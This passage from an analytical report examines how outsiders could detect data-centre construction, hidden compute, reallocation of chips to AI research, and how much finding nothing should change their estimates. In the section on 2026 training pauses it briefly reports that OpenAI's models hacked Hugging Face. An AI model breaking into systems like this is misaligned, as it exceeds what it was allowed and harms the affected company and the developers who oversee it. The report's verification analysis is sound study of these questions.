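Clymer's test has two other weaknesses. It could include only known data centres, which are probably easier to recognise than undiscovered ones. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings checked. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

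Experienced analysts can miss much larger projects in their early stages. SynMax's *UK Data Center Delays are Coming* reported that no one had cleared land for a 40 MW project at Airdrie, near Glasgow. SynMax later rechecked its images and found that clearing had begun in January 2026. The site covered much less ground than most 40 MW projects, so the early work had fallen below SynMax's usual detection threshold. SynMax already knew about the project and roughly where to look, but someone searching for an undeclared site would not. The building should be much easier to recognise once it has its cooling equipment.

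The limit will also change as chips improve, because the cooling equipment a site needs depends on its power use rather than its compute. Epoch AI expects Omaha's fifth building to have 401,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW. A 10 MW site with the same chips would have about 50,000, five times as many as Koopmanschap and Barten assumed. An agreement that set its threshold in H100-equivalents and relied on satellites would therefore become harder to enforce with each new generation of chips.

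Electricity records can also help locate data centres, which draw a high and fairly constant load, while most offices and shops use more power by day than at night. A utility could easily notice a customer that used 10 MW around the clock, but it could not be sure that the customer was running AI chips, because metal smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar patterns. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 of them, some as large as 500 MW. Power records work best in combination with overhead images, since a factory that uses power like a data centre may look quite different from above. Investigators can photograph another country's buildings from orbit without its permission, but they usually need a utility's cooperation to see its records.

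### When the owner is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten are much less confident that outsiders could detect a data centre whose owner tries to hide it. They cannot rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They give no evidence that such a site exists, and they say they did not investigate concealment in depth.

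A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit rate could, in about a month, perform as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A site with 100,000 could do so in three days. But developers now use far more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and Colossus 2 has about 11 times as much as a 100,000-chip site. A hidden site of this size would therefore be more useful for keeping a programme going in secret than for overtaking the leading companies, unless its owner had much better methods.

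Chip records set a rough upper limit on the size of any untraced cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of chips by owner and suppose that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It is unlikely that all of these would be in one place, as a cluster of that size would require.

Investigators could account for many more chips if governments helped them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published a scenario called *Plan A* in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. They would find most by looking for very large data centres and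 trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The blog post gives no range for its 98.5 per cent estimate, and small errors would matter a great deal. If the estimate applied to all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would remain unlocated. If investigators could find only 95 per cent, about a million would. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the plan does not depend on finding every chip.

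The estimate also assumes that the suppliers open their records and both governments admit inspectors. Outside observers today have neither form of access, so they will probably locate a much smaller share.

### Training across several sites

An owner can spread its chips across several sites. To train a model together, the hidden clusters of 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart described would have to exchange updates, but newer training methods reduce how much data they need to send. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these methods to weaken any limit based on site size, because several small sites could together exceed a limit that none reached alone.

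Suppose a programme has 100,000 chips in 20 places, and investigators have a 2 per cent chance of finding each one in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find at least one is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

If investigators have a 20 per cent chance of finding each of 20 sites, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But on average they would find only four, containing 20,000 chips. They might then conclude that they had found a small programme, or several unrelated ones, when most of the sites were still hidden.

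The chances of finding each site are probably not independent. If one supplier sold chips to all 20 sites, its records could expose them all at once. But if all the sites are of a type that satellite analysts tend to overlook, the chance of finding none is higher than calculated.

Links between sites are hard to see even when owners are open about them. Epoch AI usually counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. It could list two distant sites separately, with accurate figures for each, even if their owner was using both to train one model.

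Informants such as engineers may know things that images don't show, including which sites work together, who uses them and what those users are training. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or other intelligence from people.

Informants are also less likely to come forward from small sites, because fewer people work there. Suppose each person who knows a programme's purpose has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87 per cent if 200 people know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. A programme spread over many sites may need more staff in total, but most of them could run the machines without knowing what they were for.

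An informant can be mistaken or dishonest. Investigators can check an address, a construction date or the number of cooling units against satellite images, and can ask the utility about the power supply if it will cooperate. Neither can confirm what the informant says about the purpose of the work. For that, investigators would need documents, a second informant or access to the computers.

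## Accelerating with hardware already in place

Outsiders find it hard to tell what a data centre is used for, partly because its owner can change the work without altering the building. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its S-1, the prospectus for its first public share sale (analysed in October 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A developer that shares its chips this way can speed up research by giving it a larger share of them, without placing an order or applying for a permit. How much it gains depends on how it was using the chips before.

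### How developers divide their compute

Developers use some compute for final training runs, which produce the models they release, and some for experiments and other research. Most of the rest goes to *inference*, which means running finished models, mainly for customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. It estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and that the rest went to trial runs, basic research and other work such as generating training data. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread a $1 billion research cost over, but adjusting for this only raises the share spent on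 research and training from 69 to 74 per cent of the total.

By 2025 OpenAI was serving around a billion users and divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

Anthropic then shifted further towards research. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own staff's use of its Claude models, and at most 27 per cent to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it could supply, which means it was giving research a growing share while turning some business away.

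### Moving a fifth of the fleet

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI split them evenly between research and customers, each had about 870,000. Moving 348,000, a fifth of the total, from customers to research would increase research compute by 40 per cent, to 1.22 million, and reduce customers' compute by 40 per cent.

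The effect of the same move depends on the starting split. The table uses shares of spending for the 2024 and 2026 examples because nobody has published how many chips go to each use.

| Starting split | Research share before and after | Change in research compute | Change in compute for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% to 94% | +27% | −76% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% to 70% | +40% | −40% |
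| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 66% to 86% | +30% | −59% |

A developer that already puts most of its compute into research therefore gains less and hurts its customers more. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 40 per cent increase equals about three months of ordinary growth. Even if OpenAI had stopped serving customers altogether, which it could do quickly but only once, it would have no more than doubled its research compute, the equivalent of six months' growth.

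A developer can also move compute within research, and customers would not be able to tell. If final runs take 10 per cent of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the developer could double the compute for them by cutting the compute for all other research by 11 per cent. But it needs the experiments in that other research to make a large run work. Berg and Ho suggest that preparatory tests may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

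Some chips are harder to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and a developer may not control the chips used for such services, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Those chips made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Customers who lost 40 per cent of their compute would probably face slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic limited free use and raised the prices of some products when it ran short of compute in 2025. But the popularity of its coding tool caused that shortage. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If usage grew at that rate while the compute for customers stayed the same, demand alone would create a 40 per cent shortfall in about ten weeks. Epoch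 AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply across the industry in May 2026. Because demand can cause rationing on its own, rationing is weak evidence that a developer has moved chips to research.

Good service also does not show that a developer has kept its chips on the same work. In September Anthropic said that a task cost about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of both lower prices and greater efficiency. If a new model needed 40 per cent less compute per task and demand stayed the same, OpenAI in the 2025 example could move a fifth of its fleet to research without making anyone wait longer.

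### Pooling compute from several companies

A developer can also take over chips that another company was using. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic agreed between May and October 2026 to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the chips. Where SpaceX already had the chips, the deals increase Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's total.

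A government could do this on a much larger scale. Berg and Ho's study of an American national project combined pooling with a great deal of new hardware. They assumed that the government would keep up Apollo's peak share of GDP, $244 billion a year, for three years. The Manhattan Project's peak share was half as large. They also assumed that 80 per cent of the money would buy hardware, that each year's chips would do 30 per cent more computing per dollar, and that a 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds) would use 40 per cent of the chips' peak rate:

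0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244bn × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The final factor of 2 accounts for a switch from 16-bit to faster 8-bit arithmetic. When Berg and Ho instead extrapolated Nvidia's sales, they got 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two estimates.

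Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. This looks too low, because it works out at 27 MW for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 needs about 85 MW for the same number. At Colossus 2's rate, the project would need 23 GW. Later chips should be more efficient, and Berg and Ho allowed for a 40 per cent improvement each year. But they also assumed 40 per cent utilisation when estimating power, and data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity.

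Berg and Ho did not expect power to limit the project. Companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act. Berg and Ho believed it could also use the law to requisition electricity from existing plants. The government invoked the law more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating. As with chips, priority orders for turbines or transformers would delay other customers' deliveries without raising output at factories already running at capacity.

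Berg and Ho attributed about one of the project's two years to pooling existing compute, and more recent figures give nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together, the five developers had 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. At fourfold growth a year, an increase of that size takes about 11 months. A government could gain more by also taking chips from other users, since the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

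Progress would probably be disappointing for the first few months because the companies use different kinds of chips at sites far apart. Anthropic told investors that its software for spreading work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment to build". A project that took all the compute would have to cut off the companies' customers, so the public would hear about it within hours. A government that wanted secrecy would have to leave most services running and accept a smaller gain.

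### Better methods and automated research

OpenAI probably used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, according to Epoch AI. A larger run would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure to release the model. But the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's research spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The smaller final run was therefore probably not a sign that OpenAI was slowing down.

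The search for better methods itself uses a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to the first stage of training that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used. For those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. OpenAI's fleet was growing twice as fast, so a large developer could probably do this research with the compute it already had.

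Developers are also using AI to do the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out an index of how much of the company's own research and development Claude performs. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. In August Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

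The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. Anthropic compiled the figures from its own records, including staff messages on Slack, so outsiders cannot yet check them.

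Evidence that automation has already sped up AI progress is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compared two sets of tests. Anthropic's own results suggest that its recent Mythos models started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP expects a large acceleration to become more likely as companies get closer to full automation, although it thinks a shortage of data could hold progress back.

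Automated research also makes outside evidence harder to interpret. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These agents use models that are already trained, just as customers do, so a data centre used only for inference may still be supporting research. A developer that relies on agents may also be able to expand its research without hiring many more people.

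### The training pauses of 2026

Developers' pauses in the summer of 2026 provide a test of the opposite case, in which a company slows down. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It wanted to strengthen its safeguards after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI.

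Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion at the end of June 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it had signed about $245 billion more, including leases, by late October. Forlini reports that around 30 September Anthropic began committing to data centres that partners will build and manage for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. It was still signing deals with SpaceX in October.

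These dates are too imprecise to rule out a delay of a few weeks. Journalists also report different totals, from $542 billion (Forlini) to $895 billion (Muppidi and Huang), partly because they count different contracts. The increase since June is better evidence, and it shows no sign that Anthropic reduced its plans for later years.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its orders are harder to follow. But in August, the month OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Nvidia agreed to guarantee OpenAI's rent on the nine Ohio buildings. By September, Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings at Abilene. Both projects began long before the pause. They show that major work for OpenAI continued, though OpenAI could have delayed smaller orders without outsiders finding out.

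Neither company had much reason to stop building. A pause of a few weeks is short compared with the 18 to 24 months it takes to build an American data centre, and the chips can serve customers in the meantime. Stronger safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, so agents running on 100,000 chips would need about 20,000 more for monitoring.

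Anthropic could not easily have cut its orders anyway, because it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the compute. It can leave those contracts early only in limited cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. Its contracts with SpaceX are the main exception. Once their initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice and save about $3.1 billion a month. Cancelling them would be an obvious first step if Anthropic decided to slow down for a long time, but it would not prove that Anthropic had made that decision, because it might have found cheaper chips elsewhere.

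Anthropic has not promised a long slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Even an industry-wide slowdown might not reduce construction. IFP's proposal for "pacing" would move compute from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to serving customers, and both would need data centres.

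### Compute built for permitted uses

In *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to tightly limit research into more capable AI but keep building data centres for permitted uses. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, has objected to this continued building. He compares the additional compute to dry tinder, because companies could quickly turn it to research if the agreement broke down.

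Suppose research receives a tenth of all compute under the agreement. If the agreement collapsed and companies moved all of it to research, they would have ten times as much research compute. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase would normally take about 20 months. Foreign governments would get no warning from chip orders or construction, since the chips would already be running.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that limiting compute would answer this objection and would be easier to enforce. But it chose to let compute grow because a covert programme can copy better methods much more easily than it can obtain chips. If a programme had hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips and could not get any more, its share would fall below 0.4 per cent once the legal stock had quadrupled.

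The two sides worry about different failures. A larger legal stock of chips helps against a small hidden programme, but it makes matters worse if one of the governments abandons the agreement. Limiting compute would therefore be safer if governments are more likely to abandon the agreement than to cheat on a small scale, while Plan A's approach is better if they are likely to keep it but cannot find every hidden chip. Either way, inspectors would need to know how companies use their chips as well as where the chips are.

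### How outsiders could learn of a reallocation

A listed company's accounts can reveal a large reallocation of compute after the fact. Anthropic's S-1 provided an upper bound on the share of compute used to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, but it became public only on 26 October, almost four months after the period ended. If Anthropic continues to report these costs as a listed company, a shift of a fifth of its compute away from serving customers should be obvious within months, though an analyst would have to check that customers had not simply become cheaper to serve. The company does not disclose how it decides the split.

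Developers could publish how they divide their compute more often. Anthropic's September measurements include its compute allocation, but the figures reported in the press cover only safety work, which took about 6 per cent of research compute during one week in July. With weekly figures for research and customer use, outsiders could detect a reallocation much sooner, provided they could trust the figures.

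Independent evaluators could check whether existing chips have been reallocated. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that this access covers internal processes, systems and data. An evaluator who could read the records that assign jobs to chips would see a reallocation almost immediately, but the public would learn of it only if the evaluator were free to publish it.

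Employees would probably notice too. A product team that lost 40 per cent of its compute would ask why, and researchers would find it easier to get chips for experiments. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to prepare ways to control the pace of automated research, so at least some are willing to speak publicly about it. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers.

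Cloud companies may also find out when a developer accelerates on hardware already in place. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs through the chips they rent to it. All three compete with Anthropic, so they have a reason to pay attention. But they may not be able to tell training from inference, and they have little reason to publish what they learn.

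Everyone else may have to wait for the next model. If it is much better than the trend would suggest and its developer has added few chips, the developer has probably moved compute to research or found better methods. This evidence arrives late. OpenAI, for example, probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but did not release it until early 2025, about nine months after training began.

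## How much the absence of new building shows

A developer can accelerate using chips it already has, so an analyst who finds no new building cannot conclude that nobody has decided to accelerate. Finding none is still evidence against such a decision, because many developers who made it would have had to build. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a decision to accelerate leads to building that someone notices.

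Downey's *Absence of Evidence* uses the standard definition, by which an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and evidence against the claim if it is less likely. His example is unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land, so he estimates a 99 per cent chance that they would have found unicorns if any existed. The chance of finding none is therefore 1 per cent if unicorns exist and 100 per cent if they do not. This favours their non-existence by 100 to 1, but nobody has searched for AI programmes nearly so thoroughly.

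### A model of finding nothing

The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probability an analyst gives to an acceleration decision before looking. A prior of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the observation with a decision divided by its probability without one. The result is the *posterior* odds, which convert back to a probability:

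posterior probability = posterior odds ÷ (1 + posterior odds)

The likelihood ratio is convenient here because it separates what the analyst believed beforehand from what the observation adds. The philosopher Elliott Sober also uses it, and notes that other measures of the strength of evidence would require other definitions.

Three quantities determine the chance of seeing nothing after a real decision. Let q be the chance that the decision needs new hardware. Let F(t) be the chance that buying or building the hardware has left a trace within t months, and d the chance that a watcher notices the trace once it exists. Then:

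P(nothing seen | decision) = (1 − q) + q(1 − dF(t)) = 1 − q × d × F(t)

The term 1 − q covers developers that accelerate without new hardware. The rest covers those that need new hardware but have left no trace yet, or have left a trace that nobody noticed.

Assume for now that an analyst never sees anything suspicious when there has been no decision. The likelihood ratio is then the same as the expression above. If q is 0.7, d is 0.8 and F has reached 0.9, the calculation is:

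1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496

0.25 × 0.496 = 0.124

0.124 ÷ 1.124 = 0.11, or 11 per cent

The values in the table are illustrations, and every case starts from the same 20 per cent so that the results can be compared.

| Case | q | d | F | Chance of seeing nothing after a decision | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, early | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.944 | 19% |
| Company, halfway | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 15% |
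| Company, late | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.496 | 11% |
| Company, after unlimited time | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.44 | 10% |
| Open government programme | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 3.5% |
| Covert state programme | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.865 | 18% |

When F is 0.1, the analyst has learned almost nothing, because even a company that had decided to accelerate would probably have left no trace yet. By the time F reaches 0.9, finding nothing has halved the odds that the company decided to accelerate. Waiting longer barely lowers them further, because 44 of every 100 companies that decide to accelerate would never be detected: 30 need no new hardware, and another 14 leave a trace that nobody notices. The posterior therefore stays at about 10 per cent however long the analyst waits. Even an analyst who noticed every trace could lower it only to 7 per cent.

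The absence of new building is much clearer evidence about the open programme than the covert one, because a government running the open programme has to buy hardware and request the money publicly. An analyst would almost certainly know if a government had launched a programme on Apollo's scale. For the covert programme, finding nothing changes the estimate by only two percentage points.

The value of q also depends on how much the developer wants to accelerate. OpenAI could have doubled its research compute in 2025 by cutting off its customers, but a fivefold increase would have required more chips. For an acceleration that large, q is close to 1, and the late company case in the table would give 6.5 per cent instead of 11. The absence of new building is therefore stronger evidence against a very large acceleration than against a modest one.

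### When finding nothing starts to count

F rises at a different speed for each kind of trace. Suppose an analyst is watching for cleared land at a new American site, and that a developer takes between three and 12 months to find a site and get permits, with every date in that range equally likely. F is then zero for the first three months and afterwards:

F(t) = (t − 3) ÷ 9

For a decision made on 1 November 2026, F would reach 0.1 in late February 2027, 0.5 in mid-June and 0.9 in early October. Satellite images in January would show no acceleration whether or not the decision had been made.

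F changes differently over time for other traces. A listed company's purchase commitments stay hidden until it publishes its accounts, so F jumps on a single day, here around the start of February. If a developer converts an old factory and brings in its own turbines, F could be high within weeks. World chip output takes years to respond, so its F would still be close to zero at the end of 2027.

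Analysts seldom know when a decision might have been made. Suppose the 20 per cent prior is spread evenly over the past year, and the analyst has been watching for cleared land with the same q and d as before. Finding nothing changes the estimates as follows:

| Time of the possible decision | Before looking | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 months ago | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 6–9 months ago | 5.0% | 3.8% |
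| 3–6 months ago | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Last 3 months | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Any time in the past year | 20.0% | 16.5% |

Finding no new construction makes an earlier decision to accelerate less likely, but it is not evidence against a decision too recent to have led to visible building. The probability of a recent decision therefore rises slightly. A government that relies on construction for warning can never detect decisions made in the past few months.

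A similar shift happens between open and covert programmes. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 15 per cent for an open programme and 5 per cent for a covert one, and uses the first table's values for each. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of an open programme falls to 2.5 per cent and that of a covert one stays at 5 per cent. If there is a programme, it is now more likely to be covert than open, but the search has not made a covert programme more likely.

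A lack of evidence is not proof of concealment, though it is easy to treat it that way. Earl Warren did so in 1942, when he was attorney general of California. He took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that a "fifth column" was waiting for its moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in an essay on Read the Sequences that although a hidden fifth column might well delay its sabotage, an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no fifth column exists.

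### Several traces

A developer that builds a data centre usually leaves more than one trace. Suppose an analyst checks company accounts, permits and satellite images, and each has a 72 per cent chance of revealing a decision that needs new hardware (0.8 × 0.9). If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.022

Koopmanschap and Barten likewise argue that combining independent methods raises the chance of finding a hidden data centre. But the methods are often not independent. For example, surveillance aircraft need access to the country's airspace, and a hostile government can refuse that and close its power records at the same time.

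The effect of a shared cause can be large. Suppose the owner has a one in five chance of hiding everything, perhaps by working through a contractor, and that otherwise each source has a 90 per cent chance of revealing the decision. Each source taken alone still has a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9), but the chance that all three miss it is now just over 20 per cent. Starting again from 20 per cent, the posteriors after finding nothing are:

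| Sources checked | If 70% of decisions need new hardware | If all do |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 6.5% |
| Three, independent | 7% | 0.5% |
| Three, with a shared chance of concealment | 10% | 5% |

An analyst who wrongly assumed independence in the right-hand column would report a chance of one in 200 when the true figure was about one in 20. Checking the same source again helps even less, because satellite analysts who overlook a site once will probably overlook it in the next image too.

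### When everyone is building

Analysts who look for new building in 2026 will always find some, even if nobody has decided to accelerate. This contradicts the model's assumption so far that they would see none without such a decision. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world already had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, a range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and companies have been adding much larger ones since.

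Building can also have purposes other than faster AI development. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The article responds to a proposal that rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Under that policy, this mistake could start a conflict.

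During a boom, the absence of new building is stronger evidence about a developer's plans than a surge in building, because holding back is less common than spending heavily. Suppose a surge in purchases and construction has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if a developer has decided to accelerate and a 70 per cent chance if it has not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, so an analyst who initially puts the probability of a decision to accelerate at 20 per cent should raise it only to 24 per cent after seeing a surge. If there is no surge, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, and the estimate should fall to 8 per cent.

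That argument depends on the company being able to buy more. When factories are full, a decision to accelerate cannot raise total output, and the chance of a surge becomes nearly the same with or without one. The table keeps the chance of a surge without a decision at 70 per cent:

| Chance of a surge after a decision | Likelihood ratio of a surge | Posterior if there is a surge | Posterior if there is none |
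|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.29 | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.14 | 22% | 14% |
| 72% | 1.03 | 20.5% | 19% |
| 70% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the analyst's estimate does not change at all. World chip sales in 2026 are probably close to that row, because the supply of packaging and memory determines the total, so neither a jump in sales nor a flat year is good evidence of what any developer wants.

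A ratio of 1 means the data are equally likely whether or not there was a decision to accelerate, so it is no reassurance that there was no such decision. Two people who disagreed beforehand will still disagree. To make progress, they would need to know how suppliers had divided the fixed supply.

### Departures from the plan

A company's total number of chips is also weak evidence of a decision to accelerate, because the company may have planned to own that many all along. Any error in an analyst's estimate of the plan carries over into their estimate of how far the company has departed from it.

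Take a developer that would own 410,000 chips at the end of the year if it kept to its plan and 610,000 if it had decided to accelerate. Suppose the errors in the analyst's forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100,000. If the developer turns out to have 610,000 chips, the likelihood ratio is:

e^(200,000² ÷ (2 × 100,000²)) = e² = 7.4

That raises a prior of 20 per cent to 65. With less accurate forecasts, the same count shows much less:

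| Standard deviation of the forecast errors | Posterior if it has 610,000 chips | Posterior if it has 410,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 65% | 3% |
| 200,000 | 29% | 13% |
| 400,000 | 22% | 18% |

The developer and its chips are the same in every row, and only the analyst's knowledge of the plan differs. An intelligence service could therefore gain more from a copy of last year's procurement plan than from sharper satellite images.

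Outsiders rarely see such a plan, but they have partial substitutes. One is the company's published budget, so Alphabet's increases to its guidance partway through 2026 were more revealing than its total spending. Another is whether rivals also exceed their forecasts. If every large developer does so in the same quarter, the more likely cause is a new factory or a jump in customer demand. If one developer exceeds its forecast while the others fall short, a decision by that developer becomes more plausible, particularly when supply is fixed.

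A departure from the plan does not show why the developer departed from it, since the developer may only be catching up with customer demand. A developer can also decide to accelerate but stay on its old path because it can't get the extra chips. Its orders would then exceed the plan but its deliveries would not, and an analyst who counted only installed chips would lower their estimate of the chance that it had decided to accelerate, when they should have raised it.

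### Traces that owners choose to leave

Owners know that they are being watched, and some want to be seen, but the model treats any trace they leave as unintentional. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices. According to Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, an index is behaviour that is too costly to fake or too closely tied to the actor's nature.

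A press release about a new campus is a signal in Jervis's sense, because a company with no intention of building could issue the same one, perhaps to attract investors or discourage a competitor. A substation drawing 500 MW is much closer to an index, because nobody could fake the capability to run that many chips for long. But it shows only that capability, and an owner that had not decided to accelerate might run the chips in the same way.

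Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, asked how a government can make others believe its threats when it has reason to exaggerate. It can *sink costs* by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. Or it can *tie its hands* by making a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking, usually because its own voters would punish it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then back down when challenged.

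Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost that fit data centres well. *Installment costs* are fixed payments due in the future. When the United States announces a nuclear base abroad, Quek points out, it has only promised to spend money, and the cost is sunk once construction takes place. *Reducible costs* are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. Both are useful for sorting what a developer does before and during construction:

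| Step | Kind of cost | How it bears on the developer's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a campus | Tied hands, if investors or voters would punish a retreat | Weak evidence that it will build |
| Deposit refunded if the developer withdraws | Almost none | Weak evidence that it will build |
| Deposit refunded only once the site draws power | Reducible | Good evidence that it will build |
| Long contract with minimum payments | Installment | Good evidence, if the developer can't cancel cheaply |
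| Finished site | Sunk | Near proof of capability, weak evidence of acceleration |

The terms of a deposit can matter more than its size, because a speculator will readily pay one that is refunded on withdrawal. If 90 per cent of developers who intend to build would announce a campus, and 60 per cent of those who do not would also announce one, the likelihood ratio of an announcement is 1.5. An announcement would then raise the probability that the campus will be built from 20 per cent to 27 per cent. If 90 per cent of serious developers but only 10 per cent of the others would pay a deposit that they would lose by withdrawing, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises from 20 per cent to 69 per cent.

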